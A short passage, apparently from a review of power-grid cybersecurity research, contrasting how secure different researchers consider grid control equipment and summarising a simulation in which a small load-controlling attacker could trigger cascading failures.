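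Researchers also disagree about how secure the surrounding equipment is. Tjhay and colleagues focus on false readings partly because they consider the systems that carry out commands well protected. Broda-Milian and colleagues describe operational equipment as full of security problems and note that an attacker on the local network can intercept and alter data sent over two common communication protocols. They cite a simulation based on the Polish grid in which an attacker controlling less than 5% of total load could set off cascading failures by choosing the right moment. Protective relays are not a reliable backup in such a case because their disconnections help a cascade spread.
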